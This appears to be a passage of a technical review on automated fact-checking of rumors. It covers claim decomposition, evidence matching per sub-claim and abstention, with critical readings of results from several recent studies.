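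Splitting leads most directly to a wrong verdict when the splitter invents content. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, a splitter received the false claim that Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal founded the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, and wrote four sub-claims stating that they did not. All four are true, so a perfect verifier would accept them and label the original claim true.

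Splitting a text too finely produces parts that nobody needs to check, such as "I am an AI language model" from a chatbot's answer. It can also turn a true statement into false parts. For example, North America, Europe and Asia together surround the Arctic Ocean, but the sub-claim that Europe surrounds it is false.

Splitting a claim can also turn its presuppositions, the things it takes for granted, into separate sub-claims. *Reasoning-CV* (Zheng and Lee, 2025) shows GPT-4o splitting a claim that Cristiano Ronaldo and his team lost all their international matches. One of the sub-claims is that Ronaldo has a team. This is trivially true, so it mainly wastes a check, or raises the score if the system averages the verdicts. But with rumors, the presupposition is sometimes the part in dispute. "The city is hiding the second inspection report" assumes that a second report exists, and a reporter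 would check that first.

How often these errors occur depends on the splitter and the text. Bouchard and colleagues checked 410 sub-claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash had extracted from 15 answers. Only one misstated the answer (99.8% were faithful), but another 13 (3.2%) couldn't be understood on their own, and the model left out three claims. Even at 3.2%, about one in eight four-part claims would contain a part that the verifier can't interpret, if such errors were spread evenly. The answers were tidy encyclopedic prose on topics such as people, mountains and chemical elements. Posts with sarcasm, missing subjects or references to a photo are harder to split.

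Tran and colleagues tested models on simpler sentences in the style of social media, in which words such as "and" or "because" join two statements. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept every name, date and number and left no compound sub-claims. Phi-3-mini, a small open model, left 13.8% of its sub-claims compound, and a rule-based repair step reduced this to 5.7%. Asking models to repair their own splits was less reliable, and about 4% of those calls made the splits more compound. The test favors the repair rules because the researchers built its sentences with the same logic, but it suggests that a good current model makes few mechanical errors on easy sentences.

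### Verdicts with and without splitting

*MiniCheck* isolates the effect of splitting by giving the verifier the same documents whether or not the claim is split. The claims came from ten collections and were mostly sentences written by language models, with two to four facts each. When a claim counted as supported only if all its parts were supported, splitting raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy from 75.3% to 75.6%. The changes for seven smaller verifiers ranged from −3.3 to +1.2 points. Checking the parts multiplied the time and cost by two to four, depending on the collection, and GPT-4's bill for about 13,000 claims rose from $107 to $212. *MiniCheck* recommends against splitting claims at the checking stage until it clearly improves accuracy, but notes that splitting may still be necessary for finding evidence.

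Hu and colleagues varied the data, the splitting prompt and the verifier. They used 382 sentences from Wikipedia, 400 political claims from PolitiFact, 184 ChatGPT answers and 396 much longer Bing Chat answers. GPT-4o mini split these with prompts from three earlier projects: FActScore, whose prompt aims for the smallest possible facts; VeriScore, whose prompt extracts only checkable facts; and WiCE. They searched for evidence on each part separately, using Wikipedia for the Wikipedia sentences and Google for the rest, and combined the scores with the harmonic mean. The verifiers were AlignScore (a small model from 2023), MiniCheck-7B (a larger relative of the models in *MiniCheck*) and GPT-4o mini. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent.

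| Text | Verifier | Unsplit | VeriScore prompt | WiCE prompt | FActScore prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences | AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| | MiniCheck-7B | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| PolitiFact claims | AlignScore | 51.4 | 53.9 | 55.2 | 56.5 |
| | MiniCheck-7B | 59.5 | 59.3 | 59.2 | 56.7 |
| | GPT-4o mini | 58.4 | 59.4 | 58.2 | 58.1 |
| ChatGPT answers | AlignScore | 50.9 | 56.1 | 51.0 | 54.5 |
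| | MiniCheck-7B | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| | GPT-4o mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |
| Bing Chat answers | AlignScore | 50.2 | 51.8 | 54.6 | 53.0 |
| | MiniCheck-7B | 52.2 | 56.9 | 50.5 | 50.7 |
| | GPT-4o mini | 54.6 | 54.2 | 55.9 | 49.6 |

Splitting helped AlignScore in 11 of 12 comparisons but helped the two stronger verifiers in only 6 of 21. This fits Hu and colleagues' conclusion that splitting helps weak verifiers and tends to hurt strong ones. But AlignScore started close to guessing and never got above 57%, so its gains don't make it useful. The FActScore prompt produced the most parts, about four per single claim and 58 per Bing Chat answer. It did worse than no splitting in all seven comparisons with a stronger verifier.

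The study also reports large gains in F1, but these are less impressive than they look. With the VeriScore prompt, MiniCheck-7B's F1 for the label "supported" on the ChatGPT answers rose from 48.1 to 67.6, mostly because the verifier accepted more answers. Its balanced accuracy rose by only two points. Judging from the recall figures, 99 of the 184 answers are labeled "supported", so a program that accepted every answer would have an F1 of 70.

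Hu and colleagues explain the pattern with a trade-off. Let *A*(*k*) be a verifier's accuracy on text of complexity *k*, where the original text has complexity *kₒ* and its parts have a lower complexity *k_d*. Each search has a probability *eᵣ* of bringing back misleading evidence. *Eᵣ* is the accumulated search error over all the parts, and *E_d* is the chance of a splitting error. Then

accuracy without splitting = *A*(*kₒ*) × (1 − *eᵣ*)

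accuracy with splitting = *A*(*k_d*) × (1 − *E_d*) × (1 − *Eᵣ*)

For example, suppose a claim is split into four parts, and each search has a 5% chance of error, as does the split itself. The chance of at least one search error is then 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. If a weak verifier's accuracy rises from 60% on whole claims to 80% on parts, splitting raises overall accuracy from 57% to 62%. If a strong verifier's accuracy rises only from 85% to 90%, splitting lowers overall accuracy from 81% to 70%.

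These numbers are invented. Hu and colleagues didn't measure either kind of error, so the formula describes their results but can't predict new ones. It also assumes that every search error or splitting error makes the verdict wrong, which is too pessimistic because a redundant sub-claim often does no harm.

They tested the idea by changing the length of the text. When they put each Wikipedia sentence after the sentences that precede it in the article, MiniCheck-7B's accuracy without splitting fell from 80.0% to 55.5%, and splitting now raised accuracy, but only by 0.1 to 1.0 points. They kept the original labels without checking the added sentences, so some labels may be wrong. When they instead cut the ChatGPT answers into short claims, splitting those claims lowered accuracy by 1 to 3 points.

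A third, more convincing test used 3,000 texts of one to nine sentences, made from the Bing Chat answers. GPT-4o split each text into a set number of parts. For one-sentence texts, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine parts. For five-sentence texts, it rose from 0.75 without splitting to 0.86 with three or four parts, then fell to 0.79 with nine. F1 was always highest when there were no more parts than sentences. This suggests that a system should check a one-sentence rumor without splitting it.

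Better splitting recovers some of the loss. When Hu and colleagues had a model review each split for errors and rewrite it, GPT-4o mini's balanced accuracy with the FActScore prompt rose from 57.9% to 67.0% on the ChatGPT answers and from 49.9% to 56.7% on the Bing Chat answers. The reviewing model could also leave a text unsplit, which may account for part of the gain. The reviewed splits scored 0.1 to 3.0 points higher than never splitting.

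*MiniCheck* held the evidence fixed, while Hu and colleagues ran a new search for each part of a claim, so their results mix the effect of splitting with the effect of different evidence. Akhter and colleagues tested separately how much it matters which evidence each part receives and how wrong verdicts on the parts affect the final verdict.

### Reasoning about the whole claim at once

Zheng and Lee argue that splitting claims has become unnecessary. They noticed that when GPT-4o reasons step by step about a complex claim, it already goes through the key facts one by one, in a single call and with the full sentence in view. This avoids losing the link between two facts by separating them, though the model can still misjudge that link.

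When given the correct evidence, MiniCheck-7B averaged 73.3 on whole Wikipedia-based and medical claims, but 65.7 when the claims were split into parts. The drop was largest for claims in which one fact leads to the next. On claims that require combining four pieces of evidence, the score fell from 67.0 to 53.1. For example, a claim might give the home town of the director of a certain film. If the splitter writes "the director was born in Lyon", without naming the film, the verifier has no way to identify the director.

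They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to reason about whole claims, first fine-tuning it on explanations that GPT-4o wrote for the correct verdicts. The model then wrote an argument for each possible verdict, and they trained it further to prefer the arguments for the correct one. It averaged 82.1, ahead of OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview at 77.0 and GPT-4o at 74.5. The training claims came from the same three collections as the test claims, which gave it an advantage over the general models.

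This is a fairly strong case against splitting claims by default when the verifier is a capable reasoning model and already has the evidence. The case is weaker for breaking news, where much of the work is finding evidence for each part. Splitting also gives an editor a list of separate verdicts, which is easier to check than a long chain of reasoning.

### Fitting the parts to the verifier

If small parts suit some verifiers and larger ones suit others, a system could learn the right size. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, define the size of a statement by its atomicity:

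atomicity = log₂(number of facts in the statement)

A statement with one fact has atomicity 0, one with two facts has atomicity 1, and one with four has atomicity 2. Despite the name, a higher value means a less atomic statement. A verifier's confidence here is the gap between the probabilities it gives to "true" and "false". Across the tests, confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.88.

Llama 3 8B with retrieved passages was most confident when it checked one fact at a time, an older Llama model when it checked two together, and a T5 model trained for fact-checking when it checked four together. A prompt that always splits claims into single facts therefore suits only the first model.

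The system leaves the splitter and verifier unchanged and trains a small program to choose when to split. The program picks a part from the current list and either leaves it alone or has the splitter cut it in two. The reward for a split is the verifier's average confidence in the two new parts minus its confidence in the old one. If the confidence is 0.50 before the split and 0.70 and 0.60 afterward, the reward is 0.15. The process ends when the program has left every remaining part alone.

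For claims with two or four facts, this raised confidence by an average of 0.07 over four fixed splitting prompts. Lu and colleagues also report an average gain of 0.12 in accuracy, but that applies only to claims from biographies written by Perplexity's chatbot. On claims from ChatGPT's biographies, they describe the change as a negligible improvement. Their own results for four-fact claims show large losses, with Llama 3 8B as the verifier:

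| What the verifier's prompt contained | Perplexity claims, fixed prompts | Perplexity claims, trained program | ChatGPT claims, fixed prompts | ChatGPT claims, trained program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages | 0.41–0.60 | 0.66 | 0.81–0.89 | 0.65 |
| Worked examples | 0.38–0.39 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Neither | 0.38–0.39 | 0.42 | 0.80–0.84 | 0.51 |

Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to the ChatGPT claims being harder for a weak verifier. The scores suggest instead that the verifier, combined with the all-parts rule, often gave every claim the same verdict. Six of the twelve fixed-prompt scores on the ChatGPT claims are exactly 0.835, and five of the twelve on the Perplexity claims are exactly 0.392. Different splits would be unlikely to produce identical scores otherwise. If the verifier rejected every claim, its accuracy would equal the share of false claims, which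 would be 83.5% for ChatGPT and 39.2% for Perplexity. A program that only led the verifier to accept more claims would then raise accuracy on the Perplexity claims and lower it on the ChatGPT claims, as this one did.

Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, trained a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters to do the splitting. In one call, the model picks out the checkable content of a sentence, rewrites it to stand alone, lists relations such as cause, time and negation, and then writes the sub-claims. Listing the relations is meant to keep the split from dropping information, as happened with the reason in the French visa claim.

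The model first learned from about 13,700 examples by a much larger Llama model. Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward that added three scores: one for correct formatting, one for the quality of the sub-claims as judged by another model, and one for the verifier's result. The last of these is

1 − (*p* − *y*)²

where *p* is the geometric mean of the verifier's probabilities for the parts, and *y* is 1 if the original sentence is supported and 0 if it isn't. If *p* is 0.8, the splitter earns 0.96 for a supported sentence and 0.36 for an unsupported one. Unlike Lu and colleagues' reward, this one penalizes confidence in a wrong verdict.

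The table shows averages over six test sets. The verifier was MiniCheck-7B, except for Lu and colleagues' program, which kept its original verifier, Llama 3 8B.

| Splitter | Parts per text | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore prompt, Llama 8B | 22.9 | 64.3 | 65.5 |
| VeriScore prompt, Llama 8B | 8.3 | 69.6 | 69.8 |
| Lu and colleagues' program, Llama 70B | 1.7 | 64.7 | 65.9 |
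| New prompt, untrained Llama 8B | 7.8 | 68.5 | 69.2 |
| New prompt, untrained Llama 70B | 8.2 | 69.8 | 71.3 |
| New prompt, untrained Llama 405B | 8.7 | 70.5 | 71.1 |
| Trained Llama 8B | 8.1 | 71.4 | 71.8 |

The trained 8B model scored 71.8, which is 6.2 points higher than the FActScore prompt, 2.0 higher than VeriScore's and 5.8 higher than Lu and colleagues' method, though the different verifier may explain part of the last difference. With the same prompt, training raised the model's score by 2.6 points, enough to match models many times its size. The trained model also used about a third as many searches and verifier calls as the FActScore prompt.

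Magomere and colleagues call the F1 column macro-F1, but for the Bing Chat answers it is the F1 of the label "supported" alone. Lu and colleagues' method scores 67.6 on that measure and the trained splitter 59.2, but Lu and colleagues' method recognizes only 8% of the unsupported answers. Macro-F1 scores calculated from the published recall figures would be about 41 for their method and 56 for the trained splitter, which puts the trained splitter well ahead.

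Most of the gain comes from four test sets of biographical claims, the same kind of text that the reinforcement learning used. On the ChatGPT answers from Hu and colleagues' study, training slightly lowered F1, from 68.6 to 67.2. When the reward left out the quality score and covered only the format and the verifier's result, the splitter produced fewer, larger parts. This raised F1 on one set of biographical claims from 67.5 to 72.7 but lowered it on the ChatGPT answers to 64.9. So a splitter can adapt too closely to one verifier and one kind of text, and including a quality score in the reward limits this.

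The comparison also didn't test the verifier on unsplit claims. Hu and colleagues' study provides a rough baseline for two of the test sets, since it used the same verifier and also searched Google. Without splitting, MiniCheck-7B's balanced accuracy was 56.8% on the ChatGPT answers and 52.2% on the Bing Chat answers. With the trained splitter, it was 56.4% and 55.5%.

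## Matching evidence to each part of a claim

A simple version of the bridge rumor has only two parts: "A cable on the Harbor Bridge has snapped, and police have closed the bridge." A search finds six news articles. One sentence in a radio station's report is about the cable, and one in a police notice is about the closure. The rest of the text covers ferry times, the weather and the history of the bridge.

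After splitting the rumor into sub-claims, a program can follow each one with all six articles (repeated evidence) or with only the passages relevant to it (matched evidence, also called evidence alignment).

```
REPEATED
Part 1: A cable on the Harbor Bridge has snapped.
        [all six articles]
Part 2: Police have closed the Harbor Bridge.
        [all six articles again]

MATCHED
Part 1: A cable on the Harbor Bridge has snapped.
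        "Our reporter saw a broken cable near the east tower."
Part 2: Police have closed the Harbor Bridge.
        "The bridge is closed to all traffic until further notice."
```

If the evidence has *E* tokens and the claim has *m* parts, repeating the evidence for each part takes *m* × *E* tokens. Six articles of 800 tokens each total 4,800 tokens, which becomes 9,600 for a claim with two parts and 19,200 for one with four. The two matched sentences take about 30 tokens. The extra copies add no information, and they leave more of the evidence in the middle of the prompt, where many models use it least.

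Matching also keeps strong evidence for two parts of a compound claim from outweighing a contradiction of the third, which Tran and colleagues point out can happen when a verifier judges the whole claim in one pass. But if the program misses a police update saying that the bridge has reopened, the verifier never receives it.

### The experiment on PHEME rumors

Akhter and colleagues compared the two arrangements on real rumors. They selected complex posts from PHEME by counting verbs and sentences, split them with GPT-3.5 and FActScore's method, and checked the results by hand. This gave 399 rumors with 1,169 sub-claims, about three each. The evidence came from PHEMEPlus news articles published within two days of the event.

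Three doctoral students labeled the sub-claims true, false or unverified and marked the shortest passages that justified each label. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.81 on 300 sub-claims that more than one of them labeled.

Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model, then judged whether each whole rumor was true or false. In some runs, the prompt also included the students' label for each part. Akhter and colleagues left out the unverified rumors. Going by the published percentages, that leaves 193 true rumors and 81 false ones.

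| What the model received | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole rumor, all the evidence once | 0.564 | 0.607 |
| Parts with repeated evidence, no labels | 0.581 | 0.626 |
| Parts with repeated evidence, correct labels | 0.587 | 0.612 |
| Parts with matched evidence, no labels | 0.549 | 0.622 |
| Parts with matched evidence, correct labels | 0.627 | 0.656 |

With correct labels, matched evidence raised macro-F1 by 0.063 compared with checking the rumor unsplit, a statistically significant gain. Repeated evidence raised it by 0.023, which was not significant. Akhter and colleagues conclude that splitting helps only when the evidence is matched and the labels are reliable.

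In the runs without labels, matched evidence scored lower on macro-F1 than both the unsplit rumor and repeated evidence, even though people had chosen the matched passages. Matching helped when the prompt also contained the labels, which give the answer for every part.

On balanced accuracy, however, matched evidence without labels beat the unsplit rumor. The two scores together imply that the model judged more rumors false when given matched evidence. It recognized roughly 53% of the true rumors and 68% of the false ones with the unsplit rumor, compared with about 45% and 79% with matched evidence and no labels.

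The wording of the prompts may explain part of this. The prompt for unsplit rumors includes advice to "avoid requiring perfection" and a statement that a claim can be true even if some evidence is incomplete. The printed prompts for split rumors include neither. The prompt for matched evidence also defines the labels T, F and U, while the one for repeated evidence doesn't. Some of the 0.040 gap between matched and repeated evidence with correct labels could therefore come from the instructions.

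A macro-F1 of 0.627 is low for a model that already has the right answer for every part. One reason is that the labels for the parts and for the whole follow different standards. A tweet about the Germanwings crash said the plane was carrying 148 people, but the articles said 150. The students marked that part false and the other three true, while PHEME labels the whole tweet true because the crash happened as described. A strict rule that every part must be true would reject the tweet.

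Another reason is that about 34% of sub-claims are unverified. When one of these belonged to a remaining rumor, the model had to use it to reach a verdict of true or false.

### Predicted labels

Outside an experiment, no one supplies correct labels for the parts, so Akhter and colleagues had Qwen3-14B and a trained graph neural network predict the labels from the full set of articles. Qwen then used the predicted labels to judge the whole rumor. The table gives macro-F1 scores.

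| Source of the labels | Matched evidence | Repeated evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.596 | 0.434 |
| Graph neural network | 0.584 | 0.442 |

The 0.596 can't be compared with the 0.564 for unsplit rumors because the scores come from different sets of rumors. Most of the data went to training the graph network, so the runs with predicted labels used only the 240 sub-claims held back for testing, while the other runs used the full dataset. Judging by the published percentages, the 240 sub-claims belong to 78 rumors, or 55 after excluding the unverified ones. The paper gives no score for these 55 rumors unsplit, so we can't tell whether splitting them helped despite the imperfect labels.

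The comparison between matched and repeated evidence is fairer because both used the same rumors. With Qwen's labels, balanced accuracy was 0.64 for matched evidence and 0.44 for repeated evidence. Guessing would score 0.50. Only 16 of the 55 rumors are false, so the sampling error on each accuracy figure is about 0.07. The gap is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. With the graph network's labels, the macro-F1 for matched evidence had a standard deviation of 0.12 across runs.

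Even the 0.596 depends on human work. The labels were automatic, but students had picked the matched passages to justify the correct labels. A fully automatic system would have to find those passages itself.

The results for whole rumors come from one 14-billion-parameter model. Akhter and colleagues also tried Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4 Reasoning 14B, but neither could handle the structured input. Stronger models may respond differently to repeated text.

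### Two other collections

Akhter and colleagues also tested repeated evidence without labels on two fact-checking collections. On 1,181 complex claims from MMM-Fact, splitting the claims lowered macro-F1 from 0.755 to 0.688, a significant drop. On 163 claims from COVID-Fact, the score fell from 0.737 to 0.725, which could easily be due to chance.

Each MMM-Fact claim comes with six to ten sources, while each COVID-Fact claim comes with one. This fits the idea that repetition does more harm when there is more text to repeat. But the loss may also have a simpler cause, since the researchers cut off repeated-evidence inputs at 40,960 tokens. An MMM-Fact claim has two sub-claims on average, so with ten sources the prompt would exceed that limit if the articles averaged more than about 2,000 tokens. Because each sub-claim comes just before its copy of the evidence, the cut could remove the last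 sub-claim. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

Neither collection has matched passages, so these tests can't show whether matching would have prevented the loss.

### How errors on the parts reach the verdict

A verifier can mistakenly call a true sub-claim "false", or it can abstain by answering "unverified" when the evidence was sufficient. Under the three-label rule, one mistaken "false" makes the system reject a true rumor, while a mistaken abstention only leaves the rumor unverified.

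Akhter and colleagues argue that abstention limits the damage, based on a comparison of the two models that predicted labels:

| | Qwen3-14B | Graph neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Answered "unverified" | 15.8% | 35.0% |
| Answered "false" | 24.2% | 5.4% |
| False sub-claims that it found | 31% | 4% |
| "False" answers that were right | 28% | 15% |

The graph network often abstained and missed nearly every false sub-claim. Qwen gave definite labels more often and found more of the false sub-claims, but it also raised more false alarms. Final verdicts based on the graph network's labels scored slightly lower than those based on Qwen's with matched evidence (0.584 against 0.596) and slightly higher with repeated evidence (0.442 against 0.434). Neither difference means much with 55 rumors, so the claim that abstaining reduces the spread of errors from sub-claim labels to the final verdict remains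 unproven.

The last two rows are also inconsistent with the paper's description of the test set. Qwen answered "false" for 58 of the 240 sub-claims, and 28% of those answers, or 16, were right. If these 16 were 31% of all the false sub-claims, there must have been 51, but the description implies only about 21. Every sub-claim may have been given the label of its whole rumor, which would produce a total close to 51. The same figures also give Qwen a macro-F1 of about 0.38 on the sub-claims, not the 0.57 that the paper reports elsewhere. The first two rows don't depend on the correct labels, so the difference in caution is real, but how often each model was wrong is much less certain.

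### The cost of each error in breaking news

While news is breaking, labeling a true claim "false" can be the most harmful error. If a system announces that the Harbor Bridge is open when police have closed it, drivers may head toward a damaged bridge. If it confirms a false report of a closure, drivers take a needless detour and the rumor seems officially confirmed. If it answers "unverified" when the evidence is sufficient, an editor has to call the police unnecessarily. And when that evidence refutes part of the claim, the rumor also keeps spreading without a correction.

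Let *w* be the cost of a wrong verdict and *d* the cost of the delay from abstaining. If a correct verdict costs nothing, answering is better only when

probability of being wrong < *d* / *w*

If wrongly reporting the bridge open is 20 times as bad as leaving it marked "unverified" for another half hour, the system should report it open only when the estimated probability that it is open is at least 95%. For a rumor about a singer's tour dates, a much lower threshold may be enough. Neither model in the study adjusted its answers to the relative harm of errors and delays, and macro-F1 doesn't account for it.

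### Recognizing when evidence is missing

Abstaining is useful only if a model does it when the evidence is insufficient. One common error is to judge a claim refuted because the evidence does not address it. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that checks encyclopedia articles written by language models, explicitly allows its verifier to answer "refuted" only if the evidence contains a statement incompatible with the claim. Without this rule, a simple verifier confuses missing evidence with contradictory evidence and overcounts false claims.

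In *LiveFact*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond as evidence accumulates. They collected 737 news events from November 2025 and had OpenAI's o4-mini write 4,392 claims about them, which human annotators then checked. The models judged each claim using the evidence available three days before the event, on the day of the event, and three days after. In one version of the test, the correct answer was "ambiguous" whenever the evidence available by that date was insufficient. The table shows percent accuracy in that version and includes a program that always answers "ambiguous" for comparison.

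| Model | Three days before | Same day | Three days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 82.8 | 71.5 | 71.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.7 | 76.3 | 77.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.7 | 50.2 | 50.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 66.7 | 79.5 | 82.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23.7 | 66.9 | 69.4 |
| Always "ambiguous" | 84.2 | 36.4 | 33.9 |

Llama 3.3 70B gave definite answers far too early. GPT-5.2 withheld a verdict before the event and gave mostly correct answers afterward, as a newsroom would want. Xu and colleagues also praise Llama 3.1 8B for recognizing uncertainty, but its accuracy fell to 50% once the evidence was available. It may answer "ambiguous" too often.

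No model beat the constant answer on the earliest evidence, though GPT-5.2 had a macro-F1 of 0.64 there and the constant answer only 0.30. The claims are also artificial, and about a third were written to be ambiguous, so the mix differs from that of real rumors.

The opposite failure is to abstain when the evidence is sufficient. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) traced the evidence for 293 claims through a system built on a Qwen 3.5 model with 9 billion parameters. In one experiment, the collections of evidence were so small that the search almost always found the right passages. The system still answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that had a definite answer, and the prompt contained the complete evidence for 33 of them.

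In 15 of the 33 cases, the model abstained on its own. In the other 18, it gave a verdict, but a safety rule overturned it. One claim was that Labor Day could not honor workers' contributions. The model found the sentence that contradicts this and correctly reasoned that the claim was refuted, but entered "supported" in the verdict field. Because no passage supported the claim, a safety rule changed the answer to "not enough information".

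Such rules can prevent unsupported verdicts, but they can also discard correct ones. On 100 real-world claims, they lowered accuracy by six percentage points to 65%, one point below always answering "refuted". The study used a small model and claims the researchers had already used during development, so the rates may not apply elsewhere. Ten other judging setups, with models from eight families, also produced abstentions and overturned verdicts, though that test didn't check whether the evidence was complete.

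Model size may affect which failure is more common. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites earlier question-answering research in which large models tended to give wrong answers when the evidence was insufficient, while small models abstained or made mistakes even when it was sufficient.

Some newer systems have a built-in option to abstain. In *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026), an agent searches for evidence and may answer "uncertain", but the model alone decides when. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) splits a scientific claim or question into conditions, checks each against the evidence, and then uses the risk of error to decide whether to answer. This method suits the bridge rumor better, since the system could confirm the closure and still leave the claim about the cable unresolved.

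### Matching passages automatically

*Navigating the Noisy Crowd* (Gong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduced EACon, a forerunner of automatic matching. EACon picks keywords from the claim, such as "cable", "police" and "Harbor Bridge", and looks for them in each piece of evidence. If a piece matches at least two keywords, a language model summarizes that piece's information about them. EACon then splits the claim into sub-claims and checks each one separately. However, every sub-claim gets all the summaries and original passages, so the evidence isn't matched to individual sub-claims.

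The table shows macro-F1, in percent, for the open model Vicuna-13B on HOVER, whose claims require two, three or four pieces of evidence.

| Method | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna alone | 64.1 | 64.6 | 59.6 |
| Splitting only | 66.9 | 65.6 | 62.5 |
| Summaries only | 64.3 | 65.0 | 61.5 |
| Both | 68.6 | 66.4 | 63.4 |
| Both, without the original passages | 65.8 | 65.6 | 60.2 |

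Splitting alone added one to three points even though every sub-claim had the same evidence, an exception to the rule that splitting requires matched evidence. But EACon checks each sub-claim in a separate prompt, so no prompt contains several copies of the evidence. The dataset also supplied relevant passages, which leave less to filter out than full news articles. The last row shows that condensing is risky without the original passages, because the summaries left out details that the verifier needed.

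*BiDeV* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from LeRuD's, goes further and filters the evidence for each sub-claim. GPT-3.5 first replaces vague phrases such as "the writer" with names found in the evidence. It then splits the claim and, for each part, discards the irrelevant paragraphs. A smaller model, Flan-T5, makes the final checks. The table compares BiDeV with Flan-T5 alone, again in percent macro-F1.

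| Claims | Evidence supplied: Flan-T5 | Evidence supplied: BiDeV | Evidence from search: Flan-T5 | Evidence from search: BiDeV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOVER, two pieces | 73.7 | 77.6 | 69.0 | 73.4 |
| HOVER, three pieces | 65.7 | 69.9 | 60.2 | 63.6 |
| HOVER, four pieces | 58.1 | 70.6 | 55.4 | 60.4 |
| FEVEROUS | 90.8 | 92.4 | 63.7 | 69.0 |

BiDeV improved every score. Its accuracy kept rising as the search returned more documents, as it should with a useful filter, while an older system's rose and then fell. But the gains in the table also come from rewriting and splitting the claims. When the researchers removed one component at a time, the step that asks about missing names and facts mattered most, ahead of the filter.

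*Fact in Fragments* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents AFEV, a method that matches evidence to a claim one fact at a time. GPT-3.5 extracts a first fact from the claim, a search finds five candidate passages, and a trained ranking model keeps the best two. After checking the fact, GPT-3.5 uses the result to write the next one. For example, if the first check establishes that "a Catalan football club" is FC Barcelona, the next search can use that name. One or two passages per fact worked best, since fewer left gaps and more added noise.

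On HOVER, AFEV reached 78.9% accuracy, compared with 78.0% without the ranking model and 77.0% without splitting. These small gains are hard to interpret because the system still scored 77.2% with neither evidence nor worked examples, so nearly all its accuracy came from somewhere other than the matched passages. Its macro-F1 in that test was 77.1%, while in BiDeV's tests without evidence, no method reached 57% on HOVER, including two that used GPT-3.5. The cause of this 20-point gap is unclear.

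A more direct test compares the passages a model selects with those people select. Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová (2025), in *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?*, paired 186 Czech and Slovak claims with relevant documents. Two people marked the shortest passages that supported each claim, and their selections overlapped with an average F1 of 48 out of 100. Qwen3-14B, the model that Akhter and colleagues used, had an F1 of 56 against one of the two sets of human selections, higher than the F1 between the two sets.

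But the score leaves out invalid answers. The models had to copy passages word for word, and many changed the text. The least reliable, Mixtral 8x7B, failed on 61.8% of the claims. Asking for sentence numbers instead should avoid most of these failures. Jarolím and colleagues analyzed only supporting evidence, but a system for checking rumors has to find the passage that contradicts a claim, such as a police notice that the bridge is open.

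Finding the right passages also becomes harder as the collection grows. When Pavlíček and colleagues replaced their small collections with about 20 million Wikipedia passages, or with archived web pages for the real-world claims, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. More complex search methods, in which the model generated follow-up questions or chose its own searches, did not restore the lost accuracy.
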